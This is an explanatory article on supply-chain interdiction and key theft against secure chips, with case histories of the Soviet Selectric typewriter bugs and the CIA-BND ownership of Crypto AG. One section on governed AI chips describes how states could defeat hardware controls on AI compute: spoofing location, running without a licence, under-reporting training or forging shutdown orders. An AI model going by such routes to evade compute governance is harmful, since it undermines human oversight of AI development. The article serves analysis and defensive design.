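# How intelligence agencies defeat secure hardware by supply-chain interdiction and key theft

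## How secure chips depend on keys, factories and shipping

A secure chip, or tamper-resistant chip, is a circuit designed to keep the data inside it secret even from the person holding it. Bank cards, SIM cards, passports and many servers contain one. The secret is usually a key, a long random number that the chip uses to encrypt messages or prove its identity. Designers surround the key with shielding and sensors to stop anyone with probes and a microscope from reading it. Intelligence agencies have such tools, but they have often instead altered equipment on its way to a customer, secretly controlled its manufacturer, weakened its design or stolen the keys that its maker held.

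Shielding does not help if someone copied a chip's key before the vendor sold it. Such a chip can withstand every laboratory attack and still protect nothing. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe gives no security against a thief who knows the combination. A safe's owner can set a new combination on the day of delivery, but a chip's buyer often cannot change the key, because people the buyer never meets set the chip's identity in a factory.

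### What the keys do

A symmetric key is a single secret that both ends of a conversation share. If a chip and a phone company hold the same key, each can encrypt messages for the other and check where a message came from. Someone who stole a copy could read past and future messages under that key, as NIST notes, and could also forge new ones. The company needs a copy of every chip's key, so if it has ten million chips in the field, it will keep a file of ten million keys. Such a file is a master secret, meaning a single secret or database of secrets whose theft compromises many devices at once. SIM cards work this way, and American and British agencies stole SIM keys from the largest manufacturer, according to the leaked documents behind Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* (2015).

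Public-key cryptography removes the need for the second copy of the key. The chip signs messages with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signatures but not to produce them. Somebody still has to vouch that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The vendor does this as a certificate authority, by issuing a certificate, which is a signed statement that ties the public key to that chip.

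Vendors therefore still have a master secret, but it is now the signing key they use to mark firmware, certificates or licences as genuine so that devices accept them. A thief who steals one chip's device key can impersonate only that chip, while one who steals a signing key can make false data look valid. NIST warns that a thief with a certificate authority's signing key can forge both certificates and the lists that cancel them.

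### One chip from design to use

Suppose a vendor sells a small security chip for servers, meant to prove to a remote customer that the server is genuine and runs approved software. OpenTitan, an open-source design for such chips, is a good model for the chip's life cycle because the project publishes how a factory should give each chip its secrets.

The vendor's engineers first design the chip's logic. They choose encryption and signature methods from published standards and add a source of random numbers. They also store a short program and the public keys that match the vendor's signing keys in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The program and keys are the root of trust, the small part of the chip on which every other security check relies.

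A foundry then makes the silicon wafers, and a test station there burns an identifier into each chip's fuses. A second company packages the chips and tests them again. Under the plan in OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the manufacturer trusts neither company to keep secrets and can lock the chips electronically while they travel between the two plants.

Next, the chip receives its own identity and keys in a manufacturing step called personalisation. A server on the factory floor does this with an attached hardware security module, a hardened device that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. In OpenTitan, the server can generate the chip's secrets, encrypt them so that only that chip can read them, and inject them, or the chip can generate the secrets from its own random source and export only a public key. With both methods, the server endorses the chip by signing a certificate,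 which then goes to a registry.

Self-generation is safer in that no copy of the device key ever exists outside the chip, but it does not protect the endorsing key. A thief who had that key could certify a device key they had made themselves and pass off any hardware as a genuine chip. The scheme also depends on the factory server recognising a real chip before personalisation. OpenTitan assumes that the foundry and the packaging company do not collude to defeat this check, though the project considers some mitigations. A government with influence over both companies would break that assumption.

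Once personalisation is complete, software can no longer read the chip's root key. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip derives its working identity by combining the root key with several other values, including a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the read-only memory and a measurement of whether the chip is in a debugging mode. If someone alters the memory or the mode, the chip computes a different identity, which has no certificate.

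The chip now travels to a board maker, a server maker, a distributor and the customer. When the customer switches the server on, secure boot starts. The code in read-only memory checks the vendor's signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after. A distant party that later wants proof of what the server is running sends the chip a random number. The chip uses its device key to sign the number and a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. This is attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and software that a distant party can check. In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the proof ends at the maker's certificate authority, and the distant party trusts the chip because it trusts the maker's signature.

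Revocation means making devices stop accepting a lost or stolen key. This is fairly easy for a single chip, because the vendor only has to add its certificate to a published list. Revoking a stolen root key is harder because everyone who relies on it must install a replacement, which NIST says typically involves expensive physical procedures. If the only matching public key is in read-only memory, replacing it requires a new chip, which is a reason to build in spare keys from the start. Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft, and a copied key is easy to miss because the original stays in place. NIST calls undetected compromise the worst form.

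### Where an outsider could act

An attacker has at least six opportunities along the chip's path. The last is supply-chain interdiction, which means diverting equipment on its way to a customer, altering it and sending it on. The alteration is an implant, which is hardware or software secretly added to a device to give an outsider access.

| Point on the path | What an outsider could do there | What one success reaches |
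|---|---|---|
| Design and standards | Weaken an algorithm, the random number source or the chip's logic | Every device of that design |
| Ownership of the maker | Order a weakened design, or keep copies of keys | Anything from chosen customers to the whole product line |
| Factory | Alter chips or boards during production, or copy keys during personalisation | A batch or a production run |
| Key transfer | Copy files of device keys on their way between companies | Every device in the file |
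| Vendor's key storage | Copy a signing key | Every device that accepts the key, including those already sold |
| Shipping | Open the box, add an implant and send it on | The devices in that box |

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign systems and also advises the US military on protecting its own, so it knows these weaknesses as both attacker and defender. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) ranks attacks on custom chips by the effort and resources they require and by what the adversary gains. Part of the effort is getting access, which could happen at the vendor, on its network, in its design centre, at the fabrication plant, or during storage, shipment, assembly or use in the field.

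The agency considers access fairly easy to get. Its least demanding class of attacks covers those that need about six person-years of expert work or less and a single available point of access. That point can be any network connected to the internet, whatever its other protections, an American without a security clearance, or a foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain. Shipping practices that the government approves for Top Secret equipment are rated a "difficult" point of access, only one grade above available.

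The NSA ranks two of the openings very differently in its guides to field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the customer configures after purchase. The guide for the lowest of three assurance levels, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), revised in 2024, lists the compromise of assembly, keying or provisioning among the threats most likely to occur, because it takes few resources and is valuable to an attacker. An attack on the design of a whole chip family is not on that list. It appears in the guide for the most critical systems, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), which describes attackers getting in through a network intrusion or a compromised insider at the vendor or a subcontractor. The agency calls the search for malicious functions in finished hardware "near impossible" and adds that no practical amount of evaluation can guarantee their absence. Because these rankings are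 judgements about one kind of chip in American weapons and systems, the reasoning behind them applies to other secure chips more readily than the exact rankings do.

Signatures and certificates protect only parts of this path. If an adversary alters the vendor's design software during its development, the vendor will sign and ship the altered version, so the NSA gives signature checks no value against that attack. Attestation has a similar limit. One method the agency recommends for authenticating a chip that has been out of its owner's control is to have the chip sign a random number with a private key that nothing can read out. A correct answer shows that the chip is genuine but cannot reveal an implant elsewhere on the circuit board, so the agency also wants people to inspect the board's connections.

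### One device or a whole product line

Some attacks have to be repeated for every device. An attacker who opens a chip in a laboratory and extracts its device key has only that key, and the next chip takes nearly as much work. Interdiction also takes new work each time, since somebody has to find, divert and repackage each shipment. An attacker who weakens a design, copies a file of device keys or steals a signing key does the work once for a whole product line.

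Good designers try to keep laboratory attacks expensive. A secret built into a chip's logic is the same in every chip of that design, so extracting it from one would expose it in all of them. OpenTitan has such a secret, but mixes it with a root key stored separately in each chip. NIST's general rule is that the compromise of a single key should expose as little as possible. Vendors can follow this rule for device keys, but only partly for signing keys, because many devices have to accept the same signing key.

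The NSA uses the term "blind attacks" for those that hit large numbers of parts or whole device families without aiming at a particular one, and it notes that they run a significant risk of discovery. The more altered chips are in circulation, the more people may find the alteration. A stolen signing key can also reach many devices, but it avoids most of this risk because the theft alters none of them. The thief can decide later which device to target, and when. Discovery becomes likely only once the thief uses the key, because someone may then find a forged signature on something the vendor never signed.

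### Governed AI chips

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator (a processor for training and running AI models) with built-in functions that report or limit where it runs, who uses it or what it is used for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several such functions. A chip could report how much computation a training run used. Location verification would check roughly where the chip is, usually by timing its answers to signed challenges from servers at known places. Offline licensing would let the chip work only while it held a valid signed licence. All of these functions need keys, and some of the necessary hardware already exists. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, for example, has a root of trust with keys fused in at manufacture (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

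States would have reasons to defeat such a chip. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that these chips are being diverted on a large scale to the restricted countries. A government that obtained governed chips this way would want them to run without a licence or report a false location. A government under a treaty limit on AI training would gain if its chips under-reported their work. A government that held the licensing key could forge the orders that shut down a rival's machines.

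Proposals for these chips therefore name states as adversaries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold even against state-level adversaries, and for fully open designs that all parties can audit. The enclosure addresses the laboratory attack. Open designs help with the first row of the table, but auditors must still verify that the factory followed them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted designers and manufacturers among the obstacles to confidence in AI chips, especially between the United States and China. Fixing a flaw found after sale could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

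### Bypassed, not penetrated

Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of the RSA public-key system, said in his 2003 lecture for the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, that "cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces the slide and recounts his explanation that he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in through heavy-duty cryptanalysis, the mathematical breaking of ciphers, and that they usually had much easier methods. Another of his laws gives an economic reason, which is that you have to double your spending to halve your vulnerability. Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’* reports that he told a later conference that anyone trying to stop an "NSA-type attacker" would have to spend "totally unreasonable money".

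If Shamir's remark about ciphers also holds for secure hardware, an agency facing a well-built chip will target the factory, the key store or the delivery van before it tries to attack the chip in a laboratory. The evidence against this would be an agency that routinely opened finished chips one by one, or that broke a sound cipher by mathematics alone. Outsiders may not know of such successes, because a government that could read a strong cipher would guard the fact closely, whereas somebody can find a bugged machine.

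## Soviet bugs in the typewriters of the US embassy in Moscow

On the evening of 23 July 1984, an NSA technician X-rayed an IBM Selectric electric typewriter returned from the American embassy in Moscow and saw extra circuits, which turned out to be a Soviet implant. Searchers eventually found sixteen bugged Selectrics, thirteen from the embassy and three from the American consulate in Leningrad. The oldest was shipped to Moscow in October 1976.

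The fullest public account is *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), by Sharon Maneki, an NSA historian. She drew on internal reports and interviews with participants, so it is detailed but presents the quarrels from the NSA's side. The NSA was on poor terms with the State Department, which she portrays unfavorably.

The Soviets could read what these machines typed without breaking an American cipher, because the text passed through a typewriter before the embassy's cipher machines encrypted it. According to Maneki, the Americans had believed until then that the Soviets bugged the embassy only with microphones, such as the one in a carved Great Seal that hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952. Many NSA specialists expected to find the new bug in cipher equipment.

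### What the bugs recorded

A Selectric prints with a metal ball embossed with the characters. Each keystroke moves a set of small arms that turn and tilt the ball, and the combination of movements depends on the character. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with copies that had magnets in their tips. They also replaced a support bar with a hollow one containing magnetic sensors, a small memory and a radio transmitter. The bug stored up to eight characters and then sent them to a nearby listening post in a very short burst.

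The Soviets got an imperfect copy of the text. The bug could not detect the space bar, the backspace or the hyphen, because these keys do not move the ball. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, a technical reconstruction, says it also missed the shift key, so capitals looked like small letters. The bug also compressed each keystroke into four bits, which allow only sixteen values, and Crypto Museum guesses that rarer letters shared a value. NSA analysts worked out how the Soviets could have used letter probabilities to resolve most of the ambiguity.

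### How the Soviets reached the machines

Maneki writes that Soviet intelligence "most likely" installed the bugs while Soviet customs officials had control of the typewriters, before delivery. That would make this a case of supply-chain interdiction, a method the NSA later used. She cites an FBI report of March 1985, but no witness to the installation and no Soviet document. NSA's *The Year of the Spy*, a chapter of a formerly top-secret history of the agency, also says the bugs were installed in transit, but leaves open whether this happened in Moscow or Poland.

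According to the chapter, equipment for classified work was supposed to travel only with couriers, but a small share of it went by ordinary freight with the office furniture. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, could tell which typewriters were worth bugging because they had Tempest modifications, which reduce the stray signals that an eavesdropper could intercept.

Some of the physical evidence fits this explanation. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour, and Crypto Museum estimates that the whole job, including unpacking and repacking, would have taken less than an hour. Typewriters shipped later also had better bug designs. Maneki takes the shipping dates from NSA analysis reports of October 1984, and Crypto Museum lists them by destination.

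| Typewriters shipped | Destination | Number | Power for the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Batteries |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains, more advanced |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Batteries, more advanced |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains, more advanced |

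None of the later bug designs turned up in older typewriters, though some probably would have if Soviet agents had installed the bugs inside the embassy over the years.

The bugs could still have been installed inside the embassy, since Soviet citizens worked there and a half-hour installation could be done in an office at night. Maneki reports no sign that any American was involved. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years* (1987) says only that the bugging "apparently" took place while the machines travelled unguarded. The FBI tried to establish when each machine had arrived and who had used it, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

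The typewriters were more likely shipped to the Soviet Union than bought there, since the NSA has a record of shipments to Moscow and Leningrad. However, the Foreign Service Journal (2018), a magazine for American diplomats, describes them as locally purchased, in which case the Soviets could have altered them before the sale without intercepting anything.

The Soviets had little control over who would use a typewriter they intercepted. John Bainbridge, a State Department security engineer who inspected the embassy in 1978, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that they bugged as many typewriters as they could because they could not control where the machines went in the building. The thirteen bugged machines were a small share of the roughly 250 Selectrics the embassy had in 1984, which would make sense if only a few had travelled without couriers.

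### Why ordinary inspection failed

The hollow bar looked like a single piece of metal, so an inspector who took the typewriter apart would have seen nothing wrong. Radio searches also failed. Much of the American teams' equipment dated from the 1950s, and the bursts were too short for it to register. The Soviets had also chosen frequencies close to those of their television stations, so the television signals masked the bursts. They could also switch the bugs off by remote control while inspectors were in the area.

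Inspectors also had nonlinear detectors, which can find hidden electronics even when they are switched off. A nonlinear detector sends out a radio signal and detects the harmonics (multiples of the original frequency) that circuits return. The Soviet designers had built a filter into the bugs to counter this, and Maneki concludes from this that they knew how the Americans searched. Newer radio equipment might have detected the bugs, but only with luck, since the typewriter and the bug both had to be on and the receiver had to be tuned to the right range.

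The Americans twice came close to finding the bugs in 1978. Bainbridge recovered an antenna system from an embassy chimney, but nobody could work out what it was for. According to the NSA chapter, it was designed for 60 and 90 megahertz, the frequencies that the typewriter bugs turned out to use. A technician also examined the typewriters that year, but he assumed that a bug would draw power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the motor and the parts that supplied power.

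Maneki says that he found nothing because the bugs of that time ran on batteries. Her own dates do not quite support this, since a typewriter with a mains-powered bug had left for Moscow in November 1977. He may not have examined that machine, or he may have missed the change.

Another clue was that the Soviets barred their own embassy staff from typing classified text on electric typewriters. They shipped even manual typewriters to embassies in diplomatic pouches and kept them in sealed containers when not in use. The State Department did nothing to protect its typewriters.

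### The warning and the 100-day plan

The NSA began its search because it learned in August 1983 that an allied government had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. It sent analysts to examine the device, which was quite different from the typewriter bugs but so costly to develop that they assumed there were others. They also thought the KGB was unlikely to make such an effort against a US ally and not against the Americans. Crypto Museum, relying on a 2015 article by the Russian writer Alexander Korolkov, identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. The NSA has not confirmed this in its published history, and *Learning from the Enemy*, the classified original of Maneki's account, has deletions where it discusses the ally.

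The NSA proposed to remove the embassy's communications and information-processing equipment and examine it in the United States. A search in Moscow would have been less thorough and might have alerted the Soviets, who had poisoned or otherwise injured foreign technicians looking for bugs. President Reagan approved the plan, called Project GUNMAN, in February 1984. Very few people knew of it, and the ambassador learned of it from a handwritten note that the NSA team carried to Moscow. Four more bugged typewriters had reached the embassy in January, five months after the ally's warning, and Maneki mentions no attempt to guard such shipments in the meantime.

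Walter Deeley, who ran the NSA's communications security organisation, gave his staff 100 days to replace the equipment. The embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams the staff obtained often did not match the machines that had been delivered. They bought about 40 percent of the replacements and took the rest from the NSA and other sources.

The NSA could find only 50 of the 250 replacement Selectrics it needed, and these went to the most sensitive offices. Seven bugged machines therefore stayed in the Moscow embassy until inspectors knew what to look for. The official in charge of the exchange later said he had not been targeting typewriters and would have shipped the other replacement equipment without them.

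### Protecting the replacements

The new equipment was vulnerable to the same attack as the old. Over about two months, NSA staff tested each item, X-rayed it and took it apart to record any peculiarities for comparison in later checks. They coated components with a material that would show tampering and sealed equipment in plastic bags that they believed the Soviet Union could not reproduce. Burlap around the crates marked them as diplomatic cargo exempt from customs inspection, and the staples and seals had microscopic markings. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door.

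In May 1984 two couriers accompanied the equipment on a military flight to Frankfurt, where American personnel guarded it in a warehouse. Lufthansa then flew it to Moscow in stages. The Soviets switched off the embassy's lift for maintenance after the first day, so staff had to carry most of the roughly 10 tons by hand. Equipment left in the attic overnight had alarms that alerted the Marine guards. In the United States, when the usual crane at the air base broke down, the team rented another so that nothing would miss the flight and have to be stored at the base.

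As far as the NSA could tell, nobody tampered with any of it. The measures were meant to reveal a break-in and could not have kept a determined thief out of a crate. They worked only if somebody knew the markings and checked them. An NSA chemist saw how easily such safeguards could fail when she visited a Navy ship that spring. The custodian of the ship's secret keys had emptied them all out of their tamper-proof canister, and he told her that the plastic bags the canister had come in were good for storing fish bait.

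Maneki gives no price for the shipment, but the labour involved shows that protecting deliveries was much harder than bugging one. Once others had done the expensive work of designing the bug, a Soviet technician needed half an hour to install it in a typewriter, whereas the NSA needed months of staff time for a single embassy. The NSA later proposed a permanent centre for embassy security with 76 people and a budget of just over $28 million a year, according to the NSA chapter, but the State Department opposed the plan and it was never adopted. In 1988, however, the State Department built a facility to inspect and pack all the equipment it sent abroad for handling unencrypted text.

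### Finding the bug

About 11 tons of equipment came back from Moscow. Some 25 people searched it six days a week, partly in trailers. They inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the X-ray image with a known standard for that model. Deeley offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. The searchers started with the cipher equipment and found nothing for two months.

Then the technician, Michael Arneson, noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric and decided to X-ray the whole machine. The next morning, his colleagues argued over whether the X-ray showed a bug, since some newer typewriters had memory circuits. They were persuaded that it did because the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine.

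The X-ray search worked, but it was slow and depended partly on chance. Arneson said that after so many X-rays he could easily have missed the bug. A battery-powered bug would not have needed the altered switch that he noticed. The search had used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid film when the manufacturer made only about 3,000 a year, and one analyst had been discouraging the wide use of X-rays for that reason.

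Once the NSA had found one bugged typewriter, it could train inspectors from other agencies to recognise others. Maneki counts 16 bugged machines: six among the 44 typewriters that came back from Moscow, seven more in the embassy and three in Leningrad. The NSA chapter gives the same total but puts ten in the first shipment.

### What the Soviets learned

The NSA learned from the physical evidence how the bugs worked, but very little about what the Soviets had read. Maneki calls the operation a lucrative source for them and says the damage was hard to quantify because the operation lasted about eight years. Because the inventories were missing, the FBI could not reconstruct which secretary had typed on which machine. The classified original cites a State Department damage assessment of July 1985, but the passage that drew on it is redacted.

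Some of the users are nevertheless known. The NSA chapter lists the office of the deputy chief of mission, the consul general in Leningrad and the human rights officer, and says the agricultural attaché's typewriter produced some of the best information. The Wall Street Journal also reported a bugged typewriter in the ambassador's office. These are probably the machines' locations in 1984, and a typewriter could have changed offices several times since 1976. Officials cautioned the newspaper that estimates of the overall damage to embassy security were worst cases.

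Americans in Moscow came to assume that a building was bugged until someone proved otherwise. In the late 1980s Ambassador Jack Matlock refused to type messages on an electric typewriter and wrote his drafts by hand.

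## Crypto AG: intelligence agencies that owned the manufacturer

The KGB had to get hold of every typewriter it bugged. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had much easier access to the cipher machines of the Swiss company Crypto AG because they secretly owned the company from 1970. Governments around the world bought these machines to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. Many of the machines used ciphers that American or German codebreakers had designed to be breakable.

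Most of the evidence comes from two leaked internal histories. The CIA's historical staff finished one in 2004, and German intelligence officials compiled the other, an oral history, in 2008. The Washington Post read both and reported on them in February 2020, in an article that the Daily Herald also ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* adds technical detail, but it is not independent confirmation, because its authors advised the journalists and used the same documents. Both histories present the operation from the viewpoint of the people who ran it, and their figures for how much the agencies could read are the agencies' own.

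### Hagelin's understanding with Friedman

Boris Hagelin, the Russian-born Swede who founded Crypto AG, grew rich in the Second World War, when a typewriter factory in New York State built about 140,000 of his portable M-209 cipher machines for the US Army. He later moved his business to Switzerland, where export rules were looser than in Sweden. His friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, worked for the organisation that became the NSA in 1952.

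After the war the United States could read most countries' messages, largely because those countries used Hagelin's equipment. His next model, the CX-52, threatened to end this because its wheels advanced irregularly, which defeated the existing methods of breaking his machines. Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved and receive up to $700,000 in compensation for lost sales.

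Sources disagree about when this became a deal. According to the Daily Herald article, the two men shook hands on it over dinner at a Washington club in 1951. Crypto Museum writes that American officials rejected the proposal that year and that Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted it. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, dates the agreement to 1953. Nobody signed anything, but Hagelin gave the Americans details of his customers and, in 1952, a nearly finished CX-52. He did not always keep his side of the bargain. In 1957, with unsold machines piling up, he secretly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list.

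The CIA put the arrangement in writing in 1960. Hagelin received several hundred thousand dollars in compensation and at least $70,000 a year, though the two main accounts give different sums. The agency also paid him $10,000 at a time for marketing, so that Crypto AG would win government contracts over its rivals. The purpose was still mainly to keep strong ciphers from certain countries. The weak machines those countries bought instead were mostly older designs.

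### The secret purchase

By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA worried about what would happen to the company if he sold it or died. In 1967 French intelligence offered to buy it jointly with the Germans. Hagelin told the CIA about the offer, and the agency eventually agreed to join the Germans if they left the French out.

The BND bought the company on 4 June 1970 and transferred half the shares to the CIA eight days later. Crypto Museum gives the price as 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, while the Daily Herald article puts it at about $5.75 million. A dollar bought about 4.3 francs in 1970, so 25 million francs was close to the lower figure.

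To hide the sale, the agencies used a Liechtenstein law firm, a German trust company and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates and require no registered owner. The German engineering company Siemens advised Crypto AG on technology and was ready to pose as its owner if anyone asked. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The BND did the accounts and, according to the German history, handed over the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park. The partners called the company Minerva and the operation Thesaurus, and renamed the operation Rubicon in 1987.

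### How a weak cipher could pass a customer's tests

Crypto AG's electronic machines generated a keystream, a long run of ones and zeros that looks random, and combined it with the message bit by bit. The receiver's machine, set to the same key, generated the same keystream and used it to recover the message. Anyone else who could predict the keystream could also read the message.

The machines made their keystreams with shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells that each hold a one or a zero. At every step the bits move along one place and the bit at the end drops out as output. The circuit fills the empty cell by adding up the bits from certain cells and recording whether the total is odd or even. For a register with n cells, the rule for each new bit s is

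s(t+n) = c₀·s(t) + c₁·s(t+1) + … + cₙ₋₁·s(t+n−1)  (mod 2)

where each c is 1 if the designer has connected that cell and 0 if not.

A register with 16 cells can hold 65,535 patterns, not counting all zeros. If the designer chooses the connections well, it goes through all of them before repeating and produces 32,768 ones and 32,767 zeros, so a count would show an almost perfect balance. But each bit is a simple sum of earlier ones, so someone who knows 32 bits in a row can work out the connections and predict everything that follows. Crypto AG's machines used more complicated combinations of registers, but they too could produce a stream that looked random and was still predictable.

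In the mid-1960s, NSA analyst Peter Jenks realised that a circuit could be designed to produce seemingly endless random characters while repeating often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. He first tried the idea on the mechanical CX-52. Its wheels could repeat after a short cycle, which made it easy to break, so Jenks gave it a longer cycle that he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the result as a more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers. The NSA then designed the whole cipher for the company's first electronic machine, the H-460.

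A flaw of this kind is part of the manufacturer's intended circuit and adds no extra parts, so the X-rays that revealed the Soviet typewriter bugs would not have exposed it. The machines also did not normally transmit their keys. Crypto Museum knows of one exception, a voice encryptor that hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission. With the other machines, the agencies still had to intercept and break the messages, but the flaw could cut the work from months to seconds.

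According to the German history, the partners later agreed that a rigged cipher must be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found the flaw, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". Customers who ran only the standard tests would therefore find nothing wrong, and Crypto AG could blame an engineer's mistake if anyone dug deeper.

A more demanding test did expose weaknesses in some of the ciphers. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who knew nothing of the CIA's role, found that he could break the HC-500 series, the company's main product line, by comparing just 100 characters of a message with their encrypted version. He knew how the cipher worked, which makes such an attack far easier. Among customers, Italy and Egypt had found the weakness of the H-460 by 1976, and the Argentine navy found that of the HC-500 a few months after Spörndli. In 1981 the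 company released a new cipher that resisted this attack but that the company's owners could read just as easily.

### Strong machines for some customers

Crypto AG made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and one with breakable encryption for everybody else. Machines with the same name and appearance could contain different ciphers. On the HC-520, for example, a skilled engineer could change the cipher by replacing three memory chips. After complaints about the H-460, the company gave each customer its own improved cipher, which the NSA could still break with more computing power.

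The agencies could also weaken a machine's security without altering the machine. In the 1960s the CIA and NSA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different guidance on using the machines securely. A customer who followed the wrong manual would set up a sound machine insecurely.

At first, all NATO members, as well as Sweden and Switzerland, were entitled to the secure versions. The NSA kept shortening the list, and by the late 1980s its targets among Crypto AG's customers included Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, all NATO allies. The BND objected to selling allies machines whose messages could be read, and the partners often argued about it.

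### What the agencies read and earned

Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries, according to the Daily Herald article, but Dobson and colleagues put the number at over sixty. The two figures may count different things. Crypto Museum lists 62 countries that the leaked documents identify as targets, and many other customers could have bought secure machines or very little equipment.

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the encrypted messages it intercepted, and the CIA history estimates that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29 percent or less. The NSA's success by about 1980 depended heavily on the type of machine.

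| Machine | Share of intercepted traffic the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| Hagelin's older mechanical machines | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic machines with American or German influence on the design | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss rival | about 7% |

The comparison with Gretag is the best evidence that owning the manufacturer made the difference, because Gretag sold to similar governments at the same time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because fewer countries used Gretag's machines, so the NSA had less reason to build expensive codebreaking equipment for them.

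In the 1980s Crypto AG's machines at times accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, when Iranian militants held 52 Americans in Tehran, President Carter often asked how the Iranian leadership was reacting to American offers. Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, says the agency could answer about 85 percent of the time, because both Iran and Algeria, which relayed messages between the two sides, used Crypto AG equipment. According to the CIA history, 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages were readable.

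The histories are less reliable on what the intelligence achieved. According to the CIA account, the United States exploited Argentina's reliance on Crypto AG equipment to pass intelligence to Britain during the 1982 Falklands War, but the account gives no details of that intelligence. Crypto Museum, however, reports that the NSA had refused to help and that the British broke the machines themselves, using a method the Dutch navy shared from its own work. The histories also largely avoid the question of what American officials learned about killings and other abuses by governments whose messages they were reading, and whether they could have stopped any.

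For some years the operation also made money. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and by about 1980 the company had $20 million in cash. The owners spent much of their profit on other secret operations. Profits fell in the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s the company would have gone out of business without American money.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its links to the West. The company's machines therefore gave American analysts only indirect information about the two countries, from other governments' messages about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing. Sales did not always produce intelligence either. Nigeria bought a large shipment of machines, but two years later no readable messages had appeared, and a company representative found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

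### Engineers who improved the ciphers

The owners' most persistent problem was that Crypto AG employed good engineers, who thought their job was to make secure machines and kept fixing the flaws.

Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired several weak ciphers after customers complained. When he did this for Syria, the NSA found that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the chief executive dismissed him in 1977. The CIA and NSA were furious about the dismissal because they thought an angry former employee was more dangerous than a disobedient one. Frutiger gave a different account in 2020, when he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known about the operation, cooperated with it and left for reasons of conscience. Minutes of a 1975 meeting give this some support, because they show him with a CIA officer and an NSA cryptographer who were posing as consultants.

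The problem continued after he left. In 1978 the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She broke existing ciphers and designed a new one that the NSA feared it could not read. The company had made fifty machines with her cipher before managers noticed. They sold those fifty to banks and put the rigged cipher into the rest.

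The agencies decided they needed a mathematician who knew the secret and whom the engineers would respect. With the help of Swedish intelligence, they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor, in 1979. Every six weeks he met American and German codebreakers to work on new ciphers, which he presented to the company as his own. The CIA history calls him the "irreplaceable man". He could explain weak designs to suspicious colleagues and calm customers.

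### Hans Bühler's arrest

Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992, where Iran arrested him and held him for nine months. He did not know who owned the company or that its machines were rigged. Iran released him for $1 million, which the BND secretly provided after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half.

The accounts disagree about why Iran arrested Bühler. The Daily Herald article attributes the arrest to long-standing suspicion about the machines. Iran had reason to be suspicious, because in 1986 President Reagan had publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin about the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG's equipment. Crypto Museum writes that the charges, which included spying and bribery, did not mention rigged machines, and that the CIA concluded Iran had probably seized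 Bühler to exchange him for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. However, its *Crypto AG* reports Bühler's claim that his interrogators did ask about rigged equipment. Both motives may have played a part. Iran resumed buying from the company almost immediately, which would be strange if it had just concluded that the machines were unsafe.

After returning in January 1993, Bühler began telling journalists about his suspicions, and the company fired him. In 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television programme that also featured Frutiger, whose identity was concealed. Michael Grupe, then the chief executive, went on television to deny accusations that he knew were true. The CIA history says that his performance "may have saved the program".

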